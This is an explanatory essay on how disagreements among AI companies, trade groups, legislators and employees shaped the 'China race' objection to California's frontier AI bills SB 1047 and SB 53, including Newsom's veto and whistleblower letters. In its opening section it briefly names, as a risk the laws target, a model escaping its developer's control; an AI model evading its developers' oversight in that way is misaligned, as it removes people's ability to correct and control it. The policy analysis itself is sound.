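# How Divisions Inside the AI Industry Affected the "China Race" Objection to State Frontier AI Laws

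## What is the race objection, and which part of it rests on the industry's word?

The race objection is the argument that state laws on the most powerful AI models slow the American companies that build them, and so help China take the lead. Opponents of such laws have made this argument in California since 2024, and later made it in New York, Illinois and Washington. The laws apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. They aim to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

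AI developers publicly disagree about the objection. In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warned California's governor that state rules could benefit Chinese firms. A month later Anthropic, which makes the competing Claude models, endorsed the bill then before the legislature. The disagreement matters most where the objection depends on information that only the companies have, because legislators cannot verify it themselves.

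### The two California bills

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills that set off the argument. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Both bills use a threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations in training, but their requirements are very different.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above the computing line that also cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above the computing line; the heavier duties fall only on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
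| Main duties | Write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, take reasonable care, withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, protect whistleblowers |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
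| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, 30% for a repeat, where the violation does harm or poses an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

For the race objection, the main difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is the duty to withhold a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so the state could have gone to court over a launch. SB 53 has no such rule. The enacted text, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, requires large developers to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident). Developers choose the thresholds themselves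 and face a fine if they break their own framework.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, calls this "a very light-touch approach" and lists what late amendments had removed, including independent audits from 2030 and a top fine of $10 million. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that only just met the bill's cost threshold could have been fined up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for a repeat violation. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation regardless of the model's cost, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold.

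### Four premises

Stated in full, the race objection has four premises:

1. Cost: the law imposes a material cost on the developers it covers.
2. Asymmetry: the cost falls on American developers and not on Chinese ones. (This is what makes the law a unilateral handicap.)
3. Slowdown: the cost slows the American developers enough to matter.
4. Balance: the loss outweighs whatever the law adds to safety.

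It needs all of them. A law can be expensive without being one-sided, and one-sided without slowing anybody down.

Asymmetry is the easiest premise to check without the industry's help, because the statute is public. AGORA's text of SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a model above the computing threshold, and the definition does not mention nationality. On paper, a large Chinese developer that offers a model in California has the same duties as OpenAI. It is uncertain whether that developer would comply or whether the state could force it to, but a state attorney general can judge those enforcement questions at least as well as a software company can.

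Opponents of SB 53 did cite DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, as proof that small companies can build powerful models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made this argument in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, and they complained that the bill's $500 million revenue threshold exempted such companies. Closing that gap in coverage would bring more developers under the law, quite possibly Chinese ones.

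Voters elect legislators to weigh safety against the race with China, but legislators rely on the companies for information about both. After his veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who wrote that AI labs "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks", a passage that the Assembly staff quoted. The experts compared this to the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. SB 53 addresses the problem by requiring developers to disclose safety information, but it doesn't require them to disclose what compliance costs.

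Legislators have the least evidence about cost. One useful outside check is the legislature's finding, in the text of SB 53, that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. If so, a law requiring such frameworks should add only modest costs for those companies. But the information needed to estimate those costs, including staff hours, legal review and launches delayed by unfinished reports, is in the companies' own records. One critic of such requirements, whom Fortune (2026) interviewed in August 2026, said that teams, technology, internal policies and review committees all slow down development. The list is plausible but includes no numbers.

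Outsiders can readily study only part of the slowdown claim. Analysts can compare American and Chinese models and estimate how far apart they are, but only the developer can readily say whether a given rule would delay its next model by a day or by three months. Some of the predicted harms are also within the speaker's control, since a company that forecasts that developers will leave the state, or keep their models out of it, could decide to do so itself.

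Some supporters of SB 53 accepted the premise of a race with China but argued that a safety law would help the United States compete. Bruce Reed, head of AI at the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that Americans need to know AI is safe if the country is to win. On that view, a safety law speeds adoption. Reed offered no more data than the opponents did, but his claim is easier to check because it concerns public trust, which polls can measure, rather than a company's internal schedule.

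### OpenAI's letter of August 2025

The fullest version of the objection from a developer is a letter that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was still being negotiated. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), touched on all four premises but gave very little evidence for any of them.

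Near the end, Lehane wrote that companies in China are "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from rules that burden their American competitors with "inconsistent standards". He then asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race with California's aerospace and technology industries "encumbered by regulations that impeded rapid innovation". In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) made the example more specific, describing state-by-state rules "impeding transistor innovation".

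As an argument for the slowdown premise, the comparison assumes its conclusion, because Lehane describes the imaginary regulations as impeding innovation. Newsom needed to know whether a duty to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents would impede anything, and the letter gives no estimate of that in dollars, staff or weeks. Lehane did not name SB 53 or object to any particular provision of it.

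One sentence even weakens the cost premise. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European Union's Code of Practice, a set of commitments through which AI companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Lehane wrote that the code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". If that is right, OpenAI had already agreed to do much of the work that California's bill would require. The remainder might not be trivial, since two regulators can want the same facts in different forms on different dates, but it is hard to see how such duplication could decide a technological race.

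Lehane wanted California to treat a developer as compliant with state law once it had signed a parallel framework such as the EU code, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The agency he had in mind was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with which OpenAI had agreed to evaluate its models for national security risks. He argued that national bodies can run tests that need sensitive information and security expertise and that states cannot, so a state law adds little safety that better-equipped agencies would not provide. He also asked for exemptions for small developers and warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which OpenAI's post blamed for making housing much harder to build in the state.

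According to Fortune (2025), a former AI policy researcher shared the letter on X in early September. A public reply reproduced the letter with notes between the paragraphs, and its strongest notes concern the compliance proposal. A company can sign the EU code without following it, and California would have had no way to verify or enforce what a company had promised Brussels. OpenAI's agreement with CAISI was voluntary, so the company could walk away from it, and CAISI, which is not a regulator, could not have stopped a launch. The reply also pointed out that SB 53 requires developers to publish certain safety documents, while the EU code requires this only as far as publication is "necessary".

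The reply was also right about small companies. When Lehane wrote, the bill already exempted companies below a revenue threshold, then $100 million, from most of its duties. Another note reads the CEQA passage as a veiled threat that OpenAI would leave California. That reading is less convincing, since Lehane's words about being pushed out of the state concerned startups and liability. The reply disputes the burden of SB 53 and the value of the alternative, but it has no note on the paragraph about China and leaves the claim about Chinese firms unchallenged.

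SB 53 as Newsom signed it contains a much narrower version of what Lehane wanted. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own incident-reporting rules if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates California law. The provision does not cover the EU code or voluntary testing agreements. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill, alleged to Fortune that OpenAI was trying to weaken the bill's requirements. Whatever its purpose, the proposal would certainly have weakened them, because a signature would have replaced enforceable duties.

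### The same argument from trade groups and Democrats

Others made this argument before OpenAI did, and they came from more than one party. In 2024 the usual wording was "competitiveness" or "national security", often with no mention of China.

In *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), a letter of 30 August, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Consumer Technology Association told Newsom that the bill would "weaken U.S. national security", steer users to "less safe foreign models" and leave American firms struggling to keep their edge abroad. They argued that developers would face liability for misuse nobody could foresee, when no accepted standards existed for measuring the risk. That describes the burden on developers more specifically than anything in Lehane's letter, though SB 1047 was also a more demanding bill. The claim that users would turn to foreign models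 is weaker. SB 1047, like SB 53, defined developers without regard to nationality, so the groups needed to show that foreign companies would escape it in practice, and they did not try.

Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had written to Wiener three weeks earlier. In her letter of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she argued that developers would stop releasing open-source models, which others can download and build on, because the bill would hold the original developer liable for what others did with them. Small companies depend on those releases, she wrote, and much of the field's progress had come through open science, so the bill could have a "pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI". Lofgren also disputed the danger the bill was meant to address, writing that there was little scientific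 evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models.

Lofgren supported her warning that companies might withhold models from California with one example, Meta's recent decision not to release its advanced multimodal models in Europe because of the rules there. The example is fair and better than a bare prediction, but it was a company's own decision about a different law, and a legislator in Sacramento could not easily check the reasons for it. Even a member of Congress with committee staff and no stake in any developer relied on a developer's choice.

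On 15 August, Lofgren and other California Democrats in the House sent Newsom a letter about SB 1047. The eight signatories included Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo (Los Angeles Times, 2024). They stated the balance premise when they warned of "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit" (quoted in GovTech). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had already told Wiener that the bill would weaken the country's position as the global leader in technology. OpenAI also opposed the bill later that month, as PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported, and Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill".

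These letters were less independent of one another than they might have seemed to a governor counting them. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, was publicising Lofgren's letter two days after she wrote it, including the line on competitiveness. The SIIA letter cited the House Democrats' concerns to support its own. The endorsements added political weight, particularly since they came from Newsom's own party, but hardly any new facts about what the bill would cost or how long it would delay anyone.

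### The patchwork objection is a different argument

OpenAI opens its post about the Lehane letter by warning that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. About 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures that year. By the end of the post, OpenAI has combined this separate complaint with the race objection, arguing that "patchwork regulations" help Chinese firms.

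The patchwork objection holds that differing state laws are costly to comply with and that Congress should set one rule. It is separate from the race objection. If Congress copied SB 53 word for word and overrode every state law on the subject (known as preemption), that would fully answer the patchwork objection. It would leave the race objection unchanged, since American developers would have the same duties and Chinese developers could still ignore them. Similarly, if California were the only state ever to legislate, there would be no patchwork, but the race objection would be as strong or as weak as before.

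The two can reinforce each other. Fifty sets of definitions and deadlines would strengthen the cost premise, and enough paperwork could in principle slow a company down. But this is an objection to having many different laws and does not show that any one of them is too strict. SB 53 also overrides later city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so California has a single rule on the subject.

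Politicians also switch between the race objection and the argument for federal rules. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised Newsom for vetoing SB 1047 and said that the issue "should be handled at the federal level". She didn't mention competitiveness, so her statement is not an example of the race objection. Companies are easy to misread in the same way. A developer that asks Congress for one national standard has not claimed that a state law would give China the lead. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that federal rules would be better than a patchwork, but still supported SB 53.

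## How did AI companies divide over SB 1047, and why was it still vetoed?

By the end of August 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Microsoft was officially neutral. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but did not endorse it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it, as did Imbue, an AI company whose models the bill did not yet cover. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and his stated reasons had little to do with China.

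### Google, Meta and the trade groups

For most of that summer, the industry looked united against the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against it or members of trade groups that were. Transformer pointed out that membership is weak evidence of what a company thinks. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. But a Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was neutral, though it preferred a national law.

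Meta and Google objected in their own names. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and place "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quoted Google's claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment".

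Google warned about California's competitiveness with everywhere else, including other US states. If a developer moves from San Francisco to Austin, California loses jobs and tax revenue, but the developer is still in the United States. Google's warning therefore doesn't amount to the race objection, which is that the United States would lose ground to China.

Meta's complaint about open-source models came closer to the "China race" objection. Like Lofgren's, it rested on a fear of liability. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and cofounder of the AI company Databricks, connected the issue to China, predicting in The Markup that if the bill passed, open-source models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year.

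Stoica's forecast was more specific than the companies' letters because it included a mechanism and a date, but it would have been a poor test of the bill. Three of the six best open models already came from China, according to a ranking method Stoica helped devise, and no California law was in force. A Chinese lead a year later could therefore have had other causes. Wiener had also amended the bill to clarify that the duty to be able to shut a model down did not extend to open-source models, according to Lovely, but the worry about liability remained.

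### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic began the summer closer to the opponents than to Wiener. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form" and asked for many changes.

Most of the changes concerned what Anthropic called pre-harm enforcement. Under the July version, the state could sue a developer for large penalties if its safety plan fell short of the required standard, even when no harm had occurred. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance that developers had to consider. Anthropic thought the field was too young for this and saw a substantial risk that officials would be wrong about which precautions work. It wanted developers to publish a safety plan, decide what went into it, and face penalties for misrepresenting it. If a defect in the plan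 materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

Anthropic supported its view of the burden with its own experience. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting a voluntary safety framework, and applying it to a first product launch had exposed many ambiguities. After two launches, Anthropic considered the framework "a reasonable burden" for any company able to spend more than $100 million training a model. Legislators lack this sort of inside information, and Anthropic had already done much of the work the bill would require. But it gave no staff hours, costs or delays, so Wicks's committee could not check the judgement or apply it to another developer.

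Of the two letters, only the July one discusses American competitiveness. In it, Anthropic said it was "optimistic" that the bill, with the company's proposed amendments, would not "impede US competitiveness", and it made a similar point near the end. This assurance applied to an amended bill that did not yet exist, and Anthropic committed to support that bill only if the legislature accepted every amendment.

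The legislature accepted roughly half of what Anthropic wanted. It dropped the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. It also replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the state with a civil one (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). But it kept the annual audits, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the requirement that cloud providers check their customers' identities.

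On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He then listed the bill's advantages and his remaining concerns at similar length, and never asked Newsom to sign it.

Amodei's August letter directly challenged two premises of the race objection. On cost, he wrote that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", and on balance, he judged its benefits greater than its costs. He only partly disputed the slowdown premise, writing that the amendments had "greatly reduced" Anthropic's fear that the bill would hinder innovation. He discussed neither China nor American competitiveness, so he never repeated the July assurance for the version of the bill that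 Newsom received.

The claim also covers only "companies like ours." Anthropic did not publish its Claude models for others to download and modify, so its experience could not show whether the bill would discourage Meta from publishing its own. Anthropic also could not speak for startups that build on published models, the companies that Lofgren and others in Congress were worried about.

Accounts differ on how far Anthropic's August letter supported the bill. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters but added that it had fallen short of a full endorsement. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which told the story from the campaigners' side, wrote that Anthropic had dithered and "ultimately came out in support". Bloomberg's reading is closer to the text. Anyone telling Newsom that a leading developer stood behind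 SB 1047 had to leave out several of Amodei's qualifications.

### OpenAI's letter of the same day

Also on 21 August, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill and copied Newsom. OpenAI (2024) argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. Kwon wrote that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with biological or nuclear risks, and that states competing with them for scarce specialists would weaken everybody's defences.

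Kwon mentioned China once, writing that a clear federal framework would help the United States "maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China". He used China as a reason for federal rules. He did not claim that SB 1047 would burden American developers but not Chinese ones, as the race objection requires. His case for federal regulation would read almost the same without China. Lehane's letter a year later was blunter about Chinese companies.

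Kwon did claim that SB 1047 would "slow the pace of innovation" and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He supported this by quoting Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from the state. Her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, relied on Meta's decision about Europe. Kwon's company was therefore indirectly citing another AI company's choice, and repeating it added no evidence about the bill's likely effects.

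Wiener called it a "tired argument" to predict that companies would leave, Brice reported, because the bill applied to any company offering services to Californians, wherever it was headquartered. He had told startup founders that the industry made the same threat over California's 2018 privacy law and that the exodus "did not happen". This is a good answer to the claim about headquarters but a weaker one to the claim about withheld models, because a company that stops serving Californians does escape the law, though it loses a very large market.

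Kwon and Amodei disagreed most directly about whether to wait for Congress. Amodei accepted that, in theory, national-security risks "might be best handled at the federal level", but he doubted Congress would act in time. He thought serious misuse of AI could be one to three years away. He also pointed out that California could use guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute in its own rules, so a state law would not have to duplicate federal expertise.

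Kwon's alternative relied heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI and on bills that Congress had not passed. The Markup noted that the Republican Party had promised in its July platform to repeal the order, so the order was already an uncertain substitute for a state law.

### What Musk and Imbue added

Musk was the bill's best-known supporter from the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) grouped him with those who considered the bill necessary to prevent catastrophes. That view disputes the balance premise, because a large enough reduction in danger can justify some lost speed, even if compliance is expensive and the race with China is important.

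The Astral Codex Ten post singled out Musk's endorsement as the most exciting, because opponents had portrayed the bill as the work of Democrats bent on crushing progress and nobody could easily describe Musk that way. But Musk was less well placed to persuade Newsom. The Los Angeles Times reported that their relationship had soured as Musk moved to the political right and threatened to take his companies out of California. The two had also quarrelled in public over a doctored video of Kamala Harris that Musk had posted.

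Imbue addressed competitiveness more directly than any other company on the bill's side. In a statement on *Support for SB 1047*, a page that collected endorsements, it rejected the premise that safety requirements would slow developers down, describing itself as "proof that all frontier model developers can implement robust safety practices while remaining competitive". Imbue also thought the bill balanced innovation and risk appropriately.

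The statement is weak evidence. Imbue said only that it might someday develop models that the bill would cover, so it had no experience of complying at that scale, and one company's experience could not prove what "all" developers can do. Imbue also did not say which companies it remained competitive with. A company can keep up with American rivals who face the same rules while all of them fall behind a Chinese one.

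The companies that sided with the bill argued about its burdens and benefits. None of them challenged the premise of an asymmetry with China, although it was the easiest premise to challenge.

### What Newsom said before the veto

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. That left the decision to Newsom, who talked about it on 17 September at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce.

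There he did talk about competitiveness, saying "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that" and warning that signing the wrong bills over several years could have a "profound impact". Bloomberg took him to mean the state's competitiveness. Like Google's warning, that concern is separate from the China race, because California can lose its lead to other states without the country losing ground to China.

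Fortune (2024) also quoted Newsom on the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Meta and Lofgren had made the same complaint, and Stoica had based his argument about China on it. In the remarks that Bloomberg, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times reported, Newsom did not connect the complaint to China.

Newsom clearly knew that experts disagreed about the bill. In an interview at the conference, he told the Los Angeles Times that he had just watched two leaders in the field argue over it backstage, one telling him "absolutely" to sign it and the other "absolutely not". "It's divided so many folks", he said a few days before the veto, adding that with such a bill "it depends on who the last person on the call was". The split in the industry does not seem to have reassured him. When informed people contradict each other, a politician can reasonably decide to wait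 for better evidence, and Newsom gave a version of that reason when he vetoed the bill.

### The veto message

In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how SB 1047 determined which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. It also applied regardless of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He refused to settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", apparently meaning evidence about how the technology and its dangers are developing.

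These objections to the bill's aim would apply even if the United States were the only country with an AI industry. Of the four premises of the race objection, Newsom's argument mainly concerns balance, and mainly the safety side of it, since he doubted how much protection the bill would provide and wrote little about its cost to developers.

Newsom's veto message does not mention China or any other rival country. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, mentioned the risk of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", and closed by warning against "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology". These passages show that he cared about California's lead and the benefits of AI, but he did not identify anyone who would overtake American developers or explain how the bill would help that happen.

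Newsom vetoed the bill even though he sided with Anthropic over OpenAI on national security, the question that most clearly divided the companies' two letters of 21 August. He wrote that he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the national-security implications of AI, and that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Amodei had told him much the same.

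Amodei saw the bill's size threshold as an advantage because it would largely exempt smaller companies, but Newsom thought the threshold left dangerous models uncovered. Anthropic's evidence that large developers could bear the burden therefore did little to counter the veto, because Newsom had not claimed otherwise.

Business groups had given Newsom both arguments. In a letter of 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), TechNet and a dozen other groups made the race objection without naming China. They wrote that SB 1047 "opens the door for other countries to dominate the future of AI", and that these countries might not play by the same rules. TechNet's members in August had included Anthropic, which had just called the bill's burden feasible.

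The same letter said the bill equated "model size to risk" and so left cheaper, more efficient models "unchecked". Newsom made the same complaint about size in his veto message, though he may have arrived at it independently. He certainly also had the race objection about foreign domination available, but he chose not to use it.

Other opponents had not used the China argument either. NetChoice (2024), the Chamber of Progress and six other groups asked for a veto, arguing that the harms the bill was meant to prevent were "entirely theoretical" while the compliance costs were real. Their foreign example was Europe, which they cited as a warning against too much regulation.

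Supporters of the bill suspected that Newsom's stated reasons were not his real ones. The Astral Codex Ten post argued that nobody actually wanted to reject SB 1047 for leaving small models alone. Business groups did raise that objection in the letter of 6 September, although they would hardly have welcomed a bill that covered more companies. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, gives the suspicion more support because it uses the same computing threshold. Either the threshold had troubled him less than he wrote, or he minded it less once it triggered lighter duties.

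The post blamed pressure from wealthy technology investors, above all Newsom's ally Ron Conway. The Los Angeles Times confirmed that Conway was among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who had each given over $100,000 to help Newsom defeat a recall campaign. It also reported that Facebook and Google had spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 on lobbying over SB 1047 and dozens of other measures. These figures show access to the governor, but not what anyone told him. The newspaper also listed laws he had signed despite opposition from technology groups, including one on addictive social media feeds for children. If private lobbying decided the veto, the race objection may have mattered more than his veto message suggests.

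The veto also does not show that a developer's support makes no difference, because Newsom never had a clear endorsement from a leading developer. After opposing the bill as written during the summer, Anthropic gave it qualified approval about a week before the final votes, saying that its costs were probably bearable. The bill still contained audits and a power to block releases, which a cautious governor could find excessive. A firmer endorsement might have failed too, since Newsom's main stated complaint was about the bill's design.

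On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state develop the "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" he had asked for, according to Ogletree Deakins' *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill With Whistleblower Protections for Employees*. Wiener later told KQED that he had written SB 53 to fit the experts' findings. SB 53 also resembled what Anthropic had requested in July 2024. Its standard deadline for reporting an incident was 15 days, which Anthropic had proposed in place of 72 hours.

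## What did employees say that their employers did not?

While OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, 37 of their employees signed a public statement supporting it. The signatories said that frontier developers could feasibly test their models for severe harms, which is hard to reconcile with some of what the companies had told legislators. But they gave no figures for the cost of testing, and they had no special knowledge of China. Employees had their clearest effect on the bill's protections for whistleblowers.

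### The June letter and the whistleblower rules

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). TIME reported that eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

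The group addressed the companies and did not mention China or any bill. They wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but only weak obligations to share it with governments. They said confidentiality agreements stopped employees from warning the public. Whistleblower law was little help, they argued, because it mostly covers reports of illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop punishing risk-related criticism and to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts.

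Two weeks later, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter's first three paragraphs at the start of *SB 1047* (2024), their analysis of the bill for a hearing on 18 June. The quoted passage includes the warning that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The staff wrote that the bill would strengthen the companies' obligations to share what they knew. They also called its requirements "not onerous", partly because the required risk assessments resembled procedures that developers "already claim to implement". This judgement was the staff's own, as the letter did not mention the cost of compliance.

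The bill already protected some whistleblowers. In the June version, an employee could tell the attorney general that a developer was breaking the bill's rules. That did not address the letter's complaint about dangers that no rule covered. Wiener had agreed to expand the protections, and The Markup reported that by August the bill would have let employees tell the attorney general or the labor commissioner about any model capable of causing critical harm.

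It is hard to say how much of this change the letter caused. The Markup noted that the committee recommended wider protections shortly after the letter appeared, but also after Vox reported that OpenAI made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements or lose stock options worth up to millions of dollars. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she helped add the protections because industry insiders had reported feeling muzzled by non-disclosure agreements. Those insiders were not necessarily the thirteen behind the letter.

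The companies barely fought the whistleblower provisions. According to The Markup, Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about them in their lengthy letters to lawmakers, and Google declined to comment on them. The provisions also have little to do with the "China race" objection, because an engineer can call the attorney general without delaying a training run.

After the veto, Newsom's expert group also suggested protecting people who report risks in good faith, even when no law has been broken. Encode (2025) and 22 other organisations, many of them concerned with children's safety online, cited that advice in September 2025 when they urged him to sign SB 53. They also reminded him of Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, who had spoken out about social media companies without such protection. SB 53 protects employees who report evidence of catastrophic risk as well as those who report violations.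 The Governor of California (2025) listed the whistleblower protections among the law's main features on the day he signed it.

### Two former employees answer OpenAI

On 22 August 2024, a day after OpenAI announced its opposition to SB 1047, two of its former employees who had signed the June letter wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both legislative houses. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, and that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by its lobbying.

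On cost, they argued that OpenAI and other developers had "already largely agreed to" the bill's requirements, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. The bill would mainly require developers to show the public that they were keeping their word. They called the fear of an exodus from California "contrived", because OpenAI had made the same prediction about the EU's AI Act and it had not come true. Legislators can use that record to judge how far to trust the company's forecasts.

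But the two men needed no inside knowledge for any of this. The commitments were public, and they quoted Anthropic's letter of the day before for a developer's own view of the burden. Their inside knowledge from working at OpenAI was about safety. They wrote that the company had released GPT-4 too early in India, in violation of its internal procedures. In an interview that The Markup published, Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had given an OpenAI model to a few thousand users there in 2022 without approval. He believed that SB 1047, if it had been in force, would have prevented the release or led an employee to report it promptly.

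The India episode strengthens Saunders and Kokotajlo's case on safety but complicates their case on how much a law would slow companies down. If a company skips a safety step when it is in a hurry, a law that requires the step will sometimes delay a launch. Writing a voluntary promise into law causes little delay only if the company was already keeping it. Saunders and Kokotajlo would presumably have accepted the delay, but that is an argument about whether safety is worth some lost speed, which is the balance premise of the race objection.

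The two men also answered OpenAI's argument for federal regulation without mentioning China or other foreign competition. OpenAI had written the day before that the United States needed to keep its lead in AI.

### The statement of 9 September 2024

A much larger group backed the bill after it reached Newsom's desk. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* counted around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113, some of them anonymous. Citing the San Francisco Standard, Tech.co reported that 37 worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

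Those 37 are more informative than the famous names on the list. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, had already left Google. Chris Olah was a co-founder of Anthropic and Rob Keele was head of legal at Musk's xAI, and neither company opposed the bill by then. None of the three was contradicting a current employer, so none took the risk that the June letter had described.

The statement's central claim was that it is "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their most powerful models can cause severe harm, and to adopt reasonable safeguards. "Feasible" addresses the cost premise, and "appropriate" addresses balance. To support the claim about balance, the signatories warned that such models might soon widen access to biological weapons and help attackers disrupt critical infrastructure.

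The word "feasible" conflicts with what some opponents had said. Meta's Rob Sherman, among others, had complained that the standards the bill required did not exist. Three of his colleagues now said that the testing could be done. This did not fully answer his objection, because a developer can run a sensible test and still not know whether a court will consider it sensible enough.

This testimony doesn't necessarily refute the race objection, however. Its supporters only have to show that testing takes enough time or money to slow American developers down, and a feasible test could still take six weeks. The signatories didn't estimate the time or money required, and they didn't mention the annual audits or the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents in their sentence about tests and safeguards.

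### The opposing letter, and how to weigh the two

The 37 signatories were a tiny fraction of the staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and they had volunteered. Their colleagues' views are hard to know, since some who agreed may have been afraid to sign. Several of the best-known signatories had worked on safety. Saunders had led research at OpenAI on how models work internally, and Jan Leike had co-led its team working on how to control AI systems smarter than humans. They knew the subject well, but a law that requires safety work also makes people like them more important to their employers.

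Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote their own letter and also signed both the June letter and the September statement, so a legislator should not have counted the three documents as coming from three independent groups of witnesses.

Opponents of the bill had their own open letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, which listed 228 signatories by mid-September, a few of them twice. The first was Ion Stoica, the Berkeley professor who had predicted that Chinese open-source models would take the lead. Most of the others were startup founders, engineers, investors and academics. The signatories said the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small businesses.

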